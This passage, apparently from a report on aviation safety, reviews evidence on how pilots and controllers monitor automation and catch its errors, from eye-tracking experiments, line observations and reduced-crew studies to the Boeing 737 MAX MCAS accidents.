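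Crews may do no better partly because both pilots look at the same things. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) recorded the eye movements of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews, whereas most earlier studies had followed only the pilot flying. Jarvis suggests that crews may miss indications because of "parallel monitoring", in which the two pilots watch the same instruments at the same time and neglect the same ones.

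Suppose a fault is visible for ten seconds and each pilot looks at the relevant display once every 30 seconds. One pilot would catch a third of such faults. Two pilots would still catch only a third if they always looked at the same moment, but they would catch 56% if they timed their looks independently and 67% if they alternated evenly. Pilots who always looked at the same moment could therefore double their detection rate by alternating, without either looking more often. Airlines would need to check that pilots could keep alternating while talking to controllers and reading checklists.

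### What eye tracking adds

An eye tracker records where a person looks, when, and for how long. Researchers can use it to determine the share of time a pilot spends looking at each display, the longest time the pilot goes without looking at it, and whether the pilot looks at it after something changes. A missed fault shows only that the pilot didn't act, but eye-tracking data also shows whether the pilot had looked at the display.

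The distinction mattered in an experiment that Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. All of them flew only that type at work. The pilot in the other seat was helping run the experiment, so the participants had no independent partner to catch their mistakes.

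The researchers changed the assigned runway, which deleted the take-off speeds from the computer, and had a controller direct the aircraft off its planned route. They also made the cockpit show false autopilot modes. An autopilot mode determines what the autopilot does, such as hold an altitude or follow a descent path, and a short label on the main flight display shows which mode is active.

In one test, the researchers put the autopilot in a mode called VNAV ALT during the cruise. In this mode the aircraft holds its altitude and will not start down when it reaches the planned descent point. To descend on time, the pilot had to select VNAV PTH, which follows the calculated path. According to Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, the pilots responded as follows:

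| Response | Pilots, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Secured the correct mode before the descent point | 4 |
| Looked at the wrong mode but didn't change it | 9 |
| Neither secured the correct mode nor, apparently, looked at the wrong one | 7 |

With only 20 pilots, a 20% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. Even the top of that range is far below the 99% a manufacturer may need. If the four successful pilots also looked at the label, an assessor who relied only on the eye tracker would have passed 13 of the 20.

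Pilots may look at a fault without noticing it. Mumaw and Billman note that a pilot's eyes can rest on a display while the pilot thinks about a holiday or listens to a complicated radio message. People absorbed in a task can also overlook something in plain view. In a well-known experiment, nearly half of the viewers following the action in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Eye trackers can make pilots seem less aware than they are, because a pilot may notice a rapidly changing altitude from the corner of an eye.

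Other pilots may read the label correctly without understanding what it means. Many who failed to descend on time were surprised and couldn't explain why the aircraft had stayed level. A brighter label might help pilots who hadn't noticed it, but not those who didn't know what VNAV ALT does. The researchers therefore tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes after the flight.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence. The strongest of these is the pilot's action, because a pilot who makes the right correction has probably noticed the problem and understood it. Researchers can also briefly hide a display and ask what it showed, or ask pilots to say what they notice. But pilots may then start to monitor whatever they expect to be asked about, which would change the behaviour being measured.

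A neural network could make both kinds of failure more common. Pilots can learn the written rules that the 747's modes follow, but no manual can list every image in which a network will misplace a runway. A pilot may therefore look directly at the network's output without having learned any signs that it is wrong.

### Controllers and a conflict the aid missed

Controllers have an advantage over pilots in these experiments because finding conflicts between aircraft is a central part of their job. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers in simulated traffic where pilots could choose their own routes. An aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were likely to come too close.

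When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid failed to announce one conflict. Controllers working without the aid were more likely to detect that conflict. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often, whereas many of the 747 pilots had looked at the right place.

The aid therefore helped controllers in normal operation but made them more likely to miss a conflict when it failed to announce one. Suppose controllers detect 98% of conflicts without an aid. With an aid that announces 99% of conflicts, they detect all the announced ones but only half of the others. Their overall detection rate rises to 99.5%, although they have become much worse at catching the conflicts the aid misses. An air traffic control centre could sensibly install the aid for its overall benefit, but it couldn't then claim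 that its controllers would catch 98% of those missed conflicts.

### When people respond to false alarms

A system that misses fewer problems usually raises more false alarms, which may lead people to stop taking its alarms seriously. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed events mainly reduce reliance.

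*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes two experiments in which student pilots had to keep a simulated aircraft on course while watching for conflicts with other traffic. When the alerting system gave more false alerts, the students responded to it less readily but kept the aircraft on course better. They could concentrate on flying because the system was less likely to miss a conflict. A setting that produced about four false alerts for each miss improved performance on both tasks. The researchers concluded that designers can have good reason to accept more false alerts.

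*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed records of 495 conflict alerts from working controllers at American control centres, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored genuine ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert sounded.

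These controllers could see both aircraft on radar and judge whether an alert was genuine, which makes it easy to ignore false alerts without ignoring true ones. A pilot who receives an alert about a runway detector in haze may have no such evidence and must decide whether to trust the alert without it. The false alarm rate could also be much higher. In the earlier example of a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of normal images, about 99% of alarms were false. The controllers responded well when 45% of alerts were false, but that is little evidence of how people would respond when 99% are.

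High overall accuracy can hide this difference. In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid must be right about 70% of the time before people do better with it than without it. The monitor that flags 1% of normal images easily meets this standard, because it classifies 99% of them correctly. But the crew never notices the images it correctly accepts, only its alerts, and nearly all of those seem to be false.

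Doubt also slows a pilot's response, so a pilot could respond to every true alert and still be too late. In the invented landing example, the crew had only two seconds to spare even when the alert was clear. If earlier false alarms led the pilot to spend three extra seconds checking the alert, the aircraft would recover at 80 feet, below the planned minimum of 100.

### Trials of AI tools

Few published trials give licensed pilots or controllers wrong advice from a trained model and then test whether an explanation helps them catch it. Related experiments suggest what to look for in such trials.

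In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to handle flights that had to divert to another airport. They compared an AI aid that recommended airports with one that gave pilots relevant information throughout the flight. The continuous information helped pilots consider factors the system had no data on, and pilots decided faster when they had both the information and the recommendations. Continuous information may therefore help pilots notice a poor recommendation, because they already understand the situation when it appears. However, the experiment did not measure how many wrong recommendations pilots detected.

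Operators may also reject good advice. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) recorded how controllers resolved traffic conflicts, then showed them solutions that appeared to come from an automated system. Some were the controllers' own earlier solutions, disguised. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than solutions in a different style, but still rejected some of them. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that controllers are catching errors, because they may reject advice for other reasons.

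Explanations can make both problems better or worse, depending on whether they help people distinguish good advice from bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on people recruited online, who judged the tone of reviews and answered reasoning questions with help from an AI system. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct. The participants had no aviation expertise and little at stake, but the result is a reason not to assume that explanations are a safeguard.

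A trial with pilots or controllers would need to report the responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. In this invented example, 5% of an aid's advice is wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 95% | 98% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40% | 25% |
| All responses that were right | 92.3% | 94.4% |

The explanations improve the overall result because correct advice is so common, but they also lead operators to accept more wrong advice. A developer who published only the last row would present the explanations as a success and omit the row above it, which a safety engineer needs when counting on the operator to catch errors.

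### Flying with one pilot fewer

Manufacturers have proposed using automation to reduce the number of pilots on duty. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but one can rest during the cruise while the other flies for several hours without a second pilot to check their work. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would do the whole flight without that check.

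Airbus and Dassault have worked on extended minimum-crew operations, in which only one pilot is on duty during the cruise. Long flights often carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting while two remain on duty. With the change, an airline could carry fewer. Supporters argue that the cruise is usually quiet, that new automation could handle an emergency until the other pilot returned, and that pilots who had slept properly would be more alert for the landing. Airbus has tested some of this automation on an A350, including a system that can divert and land the aircraft if the crew is incapacitated.

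EASA commissioned a study of whether flights with one pilot on duty while the other rests could be as safe as today's two-pilot operations. The researchers compared the hazards of each and assessed whether safeguards could make up for the difference. In 2025 they concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. Their concerns included a lone pilot becoming drowsy or incapacitated, the loss of cross-checking, the time a resting pilot would need to become fully alert, and the controls being unattended when the lone pilot used the toilet. EASA then turned to "smart cockpit" technology that could first improve safety with two pilots.

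This finding shows that the available safeguards didn't justify the claim of equal safety, the demanding standard that supporters had to meet. It leaves open whether one pilot could ever be enough. The problem of waking the second pilot is also hard to solve with better displays, because grogginess after sleep can last 15 to 30 minutes, during which an airliner covers roughly 120 to 240 nautical miles. A newly woken pilot may be useful in a slow emergency such as a medical diversion, but probably not in one that the crew must deal with in the first minute.

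In an earlier NASA study, Bailey, Kramer and colleagues (2017) put 18 airline crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator to compare how two pilots, a reduced crew and a single pilot handled failures. When pilots flew alone, their workload rose significantly and they rated safety and performance as significantly worse. Pilots still overcame every failure in all three crew arrangements.

Manufacturers can cite this result as evidence that nobody lost control, even in a cockpit designed for two. Pilots can reply that a crew close to its limits has less capacity for a second problem. The sample was too small to settle the matter. Even if all 18 crews had faced the same failure in the same arrangement, their success would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence.

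The European Cockpit Association and other pilots' associations oppose both proposals. They argue that a second pilot is an essential part of the safety system and that the main benefit to airlines would be saving money. The experiments with crews challenge the safety argument, because if two pilots catch no more of the automation's errors than one, removing the second would seem to reduce safety only slightly.

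How many more errors go undetected with one pilot instead of two depends on how often both pilots miss the same error. If each misses 10% of errors, removing one pilot means ten times as many undetected errors when their misses are independent, but less than twice as many when the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

However, the crew experiments measured only errors by the automation. A second pilot also catches the first one's mistakes, shares the work in an emergency, and can land the aircraft if the first collapses. None of these benefits depends on being good at spotting a wrong autopilot mode. A virtual co-pilot could take over some of the work, but it would give the remaining pilot another system to supervise.

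### What simulators miss

Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, because airlines use simulators mainly to practise and test emergencies, and participants in an experiment know that researchers invited them for a reason. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) measured the effect of this expectation on 18 airline pilots. They presented three abnormal events that pilots regularly practise, first in the familiar way and then in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded appropriately and consistently to the familiar versions, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events surprised them. Good results in a routine simulator test may therefore overestimate how well a crew would respond in service.

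The frequency of problems has a similar effect. Mumaw's slides list ten planned events in the one-hour flight to Los Angeles. Some were ordinary clearance changes, but three involved false mode labels. After a few of these, a pilot would have good reason to watch the displays more closely than on a normal flight, but most pilots still missed the wrong mode before the descent.

Simulator studies can also underestimate how well people perform in real operations. A pilot may dismiss a strange indication as a simulator fault, particularly if the researchers have created an indication that the real aircraft would never show. In the 747 experiment, the participants had no real second pilot who might have questioned the mode. Some pilots may also take less care in a simulator because no lives are at risk.

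Simulator sessions are too short to show how trust develops. Mumaw and Billman note that performance on a task requiring sustained attention can decline within 15 minutes. An hour-long session can capture that decline, but not what happens after a pilot has used a system on several hundred flights without seeing it fail. Repeated sessions would help only partly, because each would remind the pilot that failures are possible.

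## Observations of ordinary airline flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) examines how well pilots check each other and the aircraft on ordinary airline flights, where nobody stages a failure and the crew has no particular reason to expect one. Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 flights at three airlines from the spare seat in the cockpit. He studied each airline's manual beforehand and noted every departure from it he could see, however minor. The study calls these departures deviations rather than errors because some were sensible, such as delaying a routine call to listen to a controller.

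He recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, with a range from 1 to 38.

| Kind of deviation | Recorded | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying, navigating, communicating and setting up systems | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| **All** | **899** | **161** | **18%** |

Dismukes and Berman estimate that fifteen deviations per flight amount to well under 1% of pilots' opportunities to deviate. One airline's checklists alone contained 197 items to read out or answer. Dismukes and Berman were more troubled that only 18% of deviations were caught, a rate they considered lower than the industry generally assumes.

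### Who caught the deviations

Of the deviations that somebody corrected, the pilot who made them caught 17%, the other pilot caught 63%, and other people, such as controllers, caught most of the rest. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers who were monitoring caught only 12.1% of those that captains made.

Berman couldn't tell from his seat whether a pilot had missed a deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet. In earlier simulator research that the study cites, the most common reason pilots gave for not speaking up was that the deviation was minor, and the second most common was that they hadn't noticed it. A first officer who points out every small lapse may create a tense cockpit, and a captain who does so may discourage the first officer from speaking up.

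Visible deviations were probably also easier to catch. Crews caught 14 of 18 mistakes with the autopilot's control panel, where a wrong entry can soon change the flight path. They caught only one of 113 failures to verify something, because skipping a check has no visible effect if the item is correct. Pilots therefore get little feedback on how well they monitor, and may not realise that their habits are slipping.

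Repeating a check didn't always catch the error. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a first officer who forgot to put the pressurisation system into flight mode. The crew then ran two checklists that covered the setting and missed the mistake both times. On another flight, the first officer swapped two digits of an assigned heading while the captain was busy taxiing onto the runway. Neither pilot noticed, and Berman spoke up to prevent a possible conflict with other traffic after take-off.

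Dismukes and Berman cite two studies with higher catch rates than their own. Crews caught 36% of errors in an observational study and 63% in a simulator study. Part of the difference is probably because Berman recorded even trivial deviations, which crews have less reason to correct. His figures also depend on his judgement alone, since no second observer could check what he recorded. He was sometimes too busy writing to see everything, and he judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, which is much less precise than eye tracking.

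### What human deviations say about watching machines

Nearly all the deviations were pilots' actions or omissions, not equipment faults, so a manufacturer couldn't use the 18% to estimate how often a crew would catch an automation failure such as a neural network's error. A pilot who hesitates to correct a captain may not hesitate to correct a machine. But a pilot who knows the job can often recognise a colleague's mistake, while a network may fail in ways that no pilot has seen.

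The lapses in monitoring are more relevant, because they would leave a machine's errors unchecked too. Berman recorded 67 occasions when pilots weren't monitoring the aircraft's state or position. He often saw pilots looking elsewhere as the aircraft began to turn or level off, usually with the autopilot on. On most of these occasions nothing went wrong, because the autopilot worked as intended.

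All three airlines required the monitoring pilot to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. Omitting this call or making it late was the most common lapse. It happened 137 times, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed the call about a third of the time. Many pilots waited for an automatic chime before making the call. The crew still heard a reminder to watch the aircraft level off, but the call was no longer independent of the automation. If somebody had set the automation incorrectly, the chime might not have sounded, and a pilot who relied on it might not have made the call.

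### How often crews deal with faulty equipment

Crews also correct for imperfect equipment, which a study of their deviations could easily miss. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and universities, used data from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers ride on a sample of an airline's normal flights. On 20% of the 9,155 flights audited worldwide, observers noted an aircraft malfunction that the crew had to deal with. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had originally entered it into the flight computer.

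Many malfunctions are minor or have a checklist that tells the crew what to do. Even if all 1,800 of those flights landed safely, the rule of three would rule out only accident rates above about one per 600 flights with a malfunction. The working group found more striking evidence in 20 major incidents, serious events that fell short of an accident. More than half of them involved a malfunction, compared with 15% of the 26 accidents it reviewed. One would expect this difference if crews usually prevent malfunctions from becoming accidents. But the group selected events that involved flight-path management and had a final report, so the figures don't give a success rate.

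The accident reports also contain evidence against relying on crews. Pilots were overconfident in automated systems in roughly a quarter of the accidents. In more than half, investigators found the pilots too detached from the control of the aircraft to take over when necessary. A crew may therefore handle a failed pump very well and still be slow to question an autopilot that appears to be working, which is closer to the case of a neural network that gives a plausible but wrong answer.

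### Counting the accidents that didn't happen

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) argues that aviation collects a lot of data on human failures and very little on human successes. It notes that human error is implicated in up to 80% of accidents, and that people have used this figure to justify plans for aircraft with a much smaller human role. Without data on how often people prevent accidents, designers can't know how much safety they would lose by removing people.

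The NASA-led team interviewed pilots and tower controllers about how they deal with routine disturbances, then looked for signs of the same behaviour in recorded flight data. In one flight, the crew changed the selected speed early enough to keep the aircraft from going too fast at 1,000 feet. The pilots and controllers could describe many such actions but rarely reported them, because they saw them as part of the job. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), written by a NASA team for the pilots' union ALPA, says that pilots spend the vast majority of their time on actions that make flights safer. This claim does not measure how many accidents those actions prevented.

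Suppose that there are two accidents per million flights, that human error contributes to 80% of them, and that crews manage a malfunction on 20% of flights. Crews would then manage malfunctions on 200,000 flights for every 1.6 accidents involving human error, or 125,000 flights per such accident.

The ratio says little about safety unless one knows how many of those malfunctions would have caused an accident without the crew:

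| Malfunctions that would have caused an accident without the crew | Accidents prevented per million flights | Accidents prevented for each one involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200,000 | 125,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 125 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1.25 |

The first row certainly overstates the benefit of having a crew, because a broken cabin light can count as a malfunction in some records. Nobody knows which of the other rows is closer to the truth. The calculation also assumes that the audited flights are typical of all flights and that nothing else would have prevented an accident if the crew had not. It leaves out accidents that crews prevent when no equipment has failed, such as by avoiding a storm, so the true benefit could also be larger than a given row shows.

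Even the right ratio would not be enough to decide whether to replace pilots, because that decision requires comparing the number of accidents pilots prevent, minus those they cause, with the same figure for the proposed automation.

### Reports and recordings

Most of what airlines know about events on their own flights comes from voluntary reports and recorded flight data. In a voluntary report, a pilot or controller describes something that went wrong, often in return for some protection from punishment. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed 734 such reports from an American database. Voluntary reports can reveal what a pilot expected to happen, why the pilot trusted a display, or what distracted the crew. But people write them from memory and choose which events to report, so an increase in reports of poor monitoring could mean that monitoring got worse or that pilots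 became more willing to admit lapses.

Recorded flight data include measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, and don't depend on anyone filing a report. An airline can search them for every flight that descended too fast, but they can't show why a flight did so, and they may not even show that something was wrong. If a controller assigns 9,000 feet and the crew sets 10,000, the data may show a perfect level-off at 10,000 feet.

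The two sources complement each other, but airlines may have trouble combining them. The working group couldn't obtain many individual reports from airlines, partly because one set of confidential reports had ended up in a civil lawsuit after an accident. A pilot who fears that outcome may not report a lapse.

Recordings are especially useful for checking how crews respond to TCAS collision warnings, when pilots have to obey the automation promptly instead of doubting it. The systems on two converging aircraft coordinate their advice so one climbs while the other descends, and a pilot who does the opposite can prevent the aircraft from separating. Delay also reduces separation. If the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, a pilot who starts after eight seconds instead of the five the designers assumed loses 75 feet.

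An airline can count the recorded TCAS advisories and measure how pilots responded to each, including those that no pilot reported. It must still interpret the results, because a pilot who didn't comply may have seen the other aircraft and judged the manoeuvre unnecessary, or may have been looking at the wrong aircraft. Training must also teach pilots which systems to question and which to obey at once. Spending five seconds checking a doubtful runway detector may be sensible, but the same delay would be dangerous with TCAS.

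### Why few catches can still mean few accidents

Crews can miss most deviations and still have very few accidents, because most deviations do no harm. Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. About 89% had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, and 2% led to further errors. Another 44 (8.5%, or about 1.4 per flight) put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly.

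Even these cases rarely become accidents, because several defences remain. In this invented example, one undesired state in 100 could cause an accident if nobody corrected it. The crew fails to correct one in 100 of these dangerous states, a controller misses one in 20 of those that remain, and an automatic warning fails to prevent one in 20 of the rest. The expected number of accidents per flight is then

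1.4 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 0.00000035

or about one accident in 3 million flights. The crew could therefore miss most deviations, as long as it corrected nearly all the dangerous states that followed.

The multiplication assumes that the defences fail independently. Suppose that in 1% of the cases the crew misses, the same cause, such as a false altitude reading, also defeats the controller and the warning. Accidents would then be about five times as common, although each defence would seem almost as reliable as before when tested separately. The total also doesn't show which defence is preventing accidents. A careful crew with a poor warning system could have the same accident rate as a careless crew with an excellent one.

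Crews can also learn the wrong lesson from risky approaches that end safely. Eleven of the 60 approaches in Berman's study were unstabilised at some point, meaning the aircraft was too high, too fast or not properly set up for landing. Eight crews continued past the height at which their airline required them to abandon the approach. All eight landed safely, although one touched down too far along the runway. A pilot who has done this several times on long runways may underestimate the risk on a short one.

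None of the 60 flights involved a sudden emergency, but Dismukes and colleagues had found in earlier work that many major accidents did. Good results on ordinary flights are therefore weak evidence of how a crew would handle a landing network that failed at 500 feet.

Minor events are an unreliable guide to accidents. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found no simple relationship between how often a type of event appeared in incidents and how often it appeared in accidents. Some errors are common but have strong defences, while others are rare and have few. This weakens the assumption that serious failures rise in proportion to milder ones, on which continuous validation may depend.

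### The missing denominator

A catch rate is the number of faults that somebody caught divided by the number that occurred. Berman could count deviations that the crew missed, but not those that he missed too. Voluntary reports cover only problems that somebody noticed, and an airline searching flight data finds only the kinds of event it has thought to look for.

A second observer on a flight would make it possible to estimate how many deviations both observers missed. Suppose one observer records 15 deviations, the other records 12, and 9 appear on both lists. The second observer has found 9 of the first one's 15, or 60%. If the two work independently, the second has probably found about 60% of all the deviations, which suggests a total of 20. Together they recorded 18, so about two went unrecorded. But if some deviations are hard for anyone to see, the observers will tend to miss the same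 ones and the estimate will be too low. This estimate was not possible in Berman's study, because only one observer could go on each flight.

A second observer in the cockpit might not help at all in detecting a neural network's errors. If the network misplaced a runway slightly on a clear day and the pilots landed by looking out of the window, neither they nor the observer would have reason to record an error. The airline could count the error only if it had stored the image and someone later worked out where the network should have placed the runway.

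## Accidents and incidents in which automation malfunctioned

When an automation malfunction kills or injures people, investigators examine flight recorders, maintenance records and design documents, and usually publish their findings. These official reports therefore describe how a fault began, what the crew noticed and what they did in more detail than observations of normal flights do. All the systems in the cases below were conventional programs that did not use machine learning, so the cases show how crews and regulators deal with failing automation, but not how neural networks fail.

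### One sensor and a function the pilots didn't know about

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added a program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack passed a threshold while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation of the first crash, Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

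The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, even in normal flight. A pilot could stop or reverse this movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but doing so reset MCAS, which could start again five seconds later. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer's motor, and the pilots then had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped electric nose-down movement, but on this aircraft Boeing disabled that feature while MCAS was active.

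Boeing at first limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. After flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations could take the stabilizer to its nose-down stop. Boeing did not update all the safety documents, and KNKT found that some FAA specialists may not have known about the change. The FAA also accepted Boeing's proposal to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, on the grounds that it worked automatically and crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation.

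Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure because it assumed the crew would correct it. A hazardous classification would have required a more detailed failure analysis, which KNKT says could have exposed the dependence on one sensor. The assumption about pilots therefore affected the equipment's design as well as its instructions.

### The flight that landed

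On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. A test after installation should have revealed the error. The engineer said the aircraft passed, but he didn't record the values, and the photographs he gave investigators as proof showed a different aircraft.

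That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta as flight 043. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on at take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. The captain compared his instruments with the first officer's and the standby display, worked out that his own were wrong, and gave the first officer control. He had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before departure, which helped him identify the problem.

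An off-duty Lion Air pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned the captain, who was looking down for a checklist, that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the controls increasingly heavy. The captain then noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself and used the cutout switches to cut power to its motor. When he switched the motor back on a few minutes later, the movement returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again and the crew flew to Jakarta with manual trim.

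The off-duty pilot could watch the aircraft while the other two pilots were busy, which is the kind of check redundant oversight is supposed to provide. But KNKT does not credit him with the diagnosis, and one flight is not enough evidence that the crew would have failed without him.

After landing, the captain reported disagreements between the airspeed and altitude displays and a warning about control-column pressure. He did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The MAX should also have displayed an alert that its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error that Boeing and the FAA had missed disabled it. The engineers in Jakarta therefore had little reason to suspect the new sensor. The captain also filed a safety report online, outside office hours. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had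 crashed.

### The two flights that crashed

The aircraft took off as flight 610 with 189 people on board. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew soon extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for about two minutes. They then retracted the flaps a second time, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of why.

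Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it with electric trim each time but did not tell the first officer that he was having to do this repeatedly. The first officer was finding and reading the unreliable airspeed checklist, which did not cover the stabilizer. He also handled the radio, and the controller gave the crew eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem.

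This crew also sought a third person's help when the captain asked a flight attendant to fetch an engineer travelling as a passenger. Someone apparently entered the cockpit, but the crew still didn't reach the right diagnosis. Soon afterwards the captain handed control to the first officer, who used too little trim to counter MCAS. The force needed to hold the column reached 103 pounds, well over the 75 pounds the rules allow for short periods. About a minute after the handover, the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

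On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The stick shaker and several alerts came on, and MCAS activated once the flaps were up. The captain only partly reversed the nose-down trim from the first activation. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

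Disconnecting the stabilizer trim motor stopped MCAS but left the aircraft out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. They tried to turn the stabilizer wheel by hand, without success. The flight recorder shows two short electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the motor had probably been reconnected. MCAS activated five seconds after those inputs, and the aircraft dived into the ground with 157 people on board.

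The investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian authority's statement of probable cause begins with repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false sensor reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopian report left them out (NTSB, 2022). It later said that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). The two positions are compatible, since a crew's response can contribute to a crash even if a poor design created the situation they were responding to.

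### What Boeing assumed and what the crews did

The NTSB's September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, compared Boeing's expectations with preliminary data from all three flights. KNKT later added exact response times for the Lion Air crews.

| Boeing's assumption | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew responds within 3 seconds | Pulled back on the column after 2–3 seconds | Pulled back within 2 seconds; used electric trim only after 10 | Used electric trim about 3 seconds after the first 9-second activation ended |
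| The crew promptly trims away the extra force | Not consistently | The captain mostly did; the first officer did not | Only partly |
| If the movement continues, the crew follows the runaway-stabilizer checklist | After 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations | Never | Apparently used the cutout switches, but later reconnected the motor |

The three-second assumption concerned pilots' first response, and the Lion Air 043 crew met it by pulling back on the column. They took 3 minutes 40 seconds to recognise the cause, which they had to do before they could stop the fault. Comparing the two times therefore makes the crew seem slower than they were. Both Lion Air captains could have passed a test that measured only reaction time, but it would not have shown whether either understood the fault.

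Boeing's simulator tests made the problem easier to diagnose than it was in flight. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger it, so the test pilots did not face the stick shaker and conflicting displays that the sensor would also cause. The pilots also never experienced the full 2.5 degrees of movement or repeated activations. Boeing had discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single activation, because it assumed that pilots would fully correct each one before the next began.

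The real activations also differed from the runaway stabilizer pilots had trained for, which moves continuously. MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches, then waited five seconds before starting again. The stick shaker's noise may have drowned out the sound of the stabilizer wheel turning. KNKT concluded that the crews were responding to the growing force on the column, not to MCAS itself.

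The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It noted a similar problem on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of messages did not help the crew recognise that their airspeed probes were blocked. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, so other manufacturers could have made the same mistake.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to reassess the MAX and other airliners, taking into account all the alerts a fault could cause, and to change designs, procedures or training where necessary. It asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to require their use. It also called for systems that show pilots which of several alerts to deal with first. A study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that there was no method for calculating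 the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019 but that certification did not require them.

### The 132 days between the crashes

Between the two crashes, regulators had a chance to recognise and correct a dangerous design already in service. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive describing the signs of repeated nose-down movement caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. The FAA told pilots to set the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Boeing began work on a software correction, but the fleet continued to fly with the original MCAS.

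The FAA had found the danger quickly, but its temporary remedy, a directive, depended on the pilots' response. The agency estimated the remaining risk in December 2018, in an analysis that a US House committee made public a year later. Without a change to MCAS, the FAA expected about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive successfully within ten seconds.

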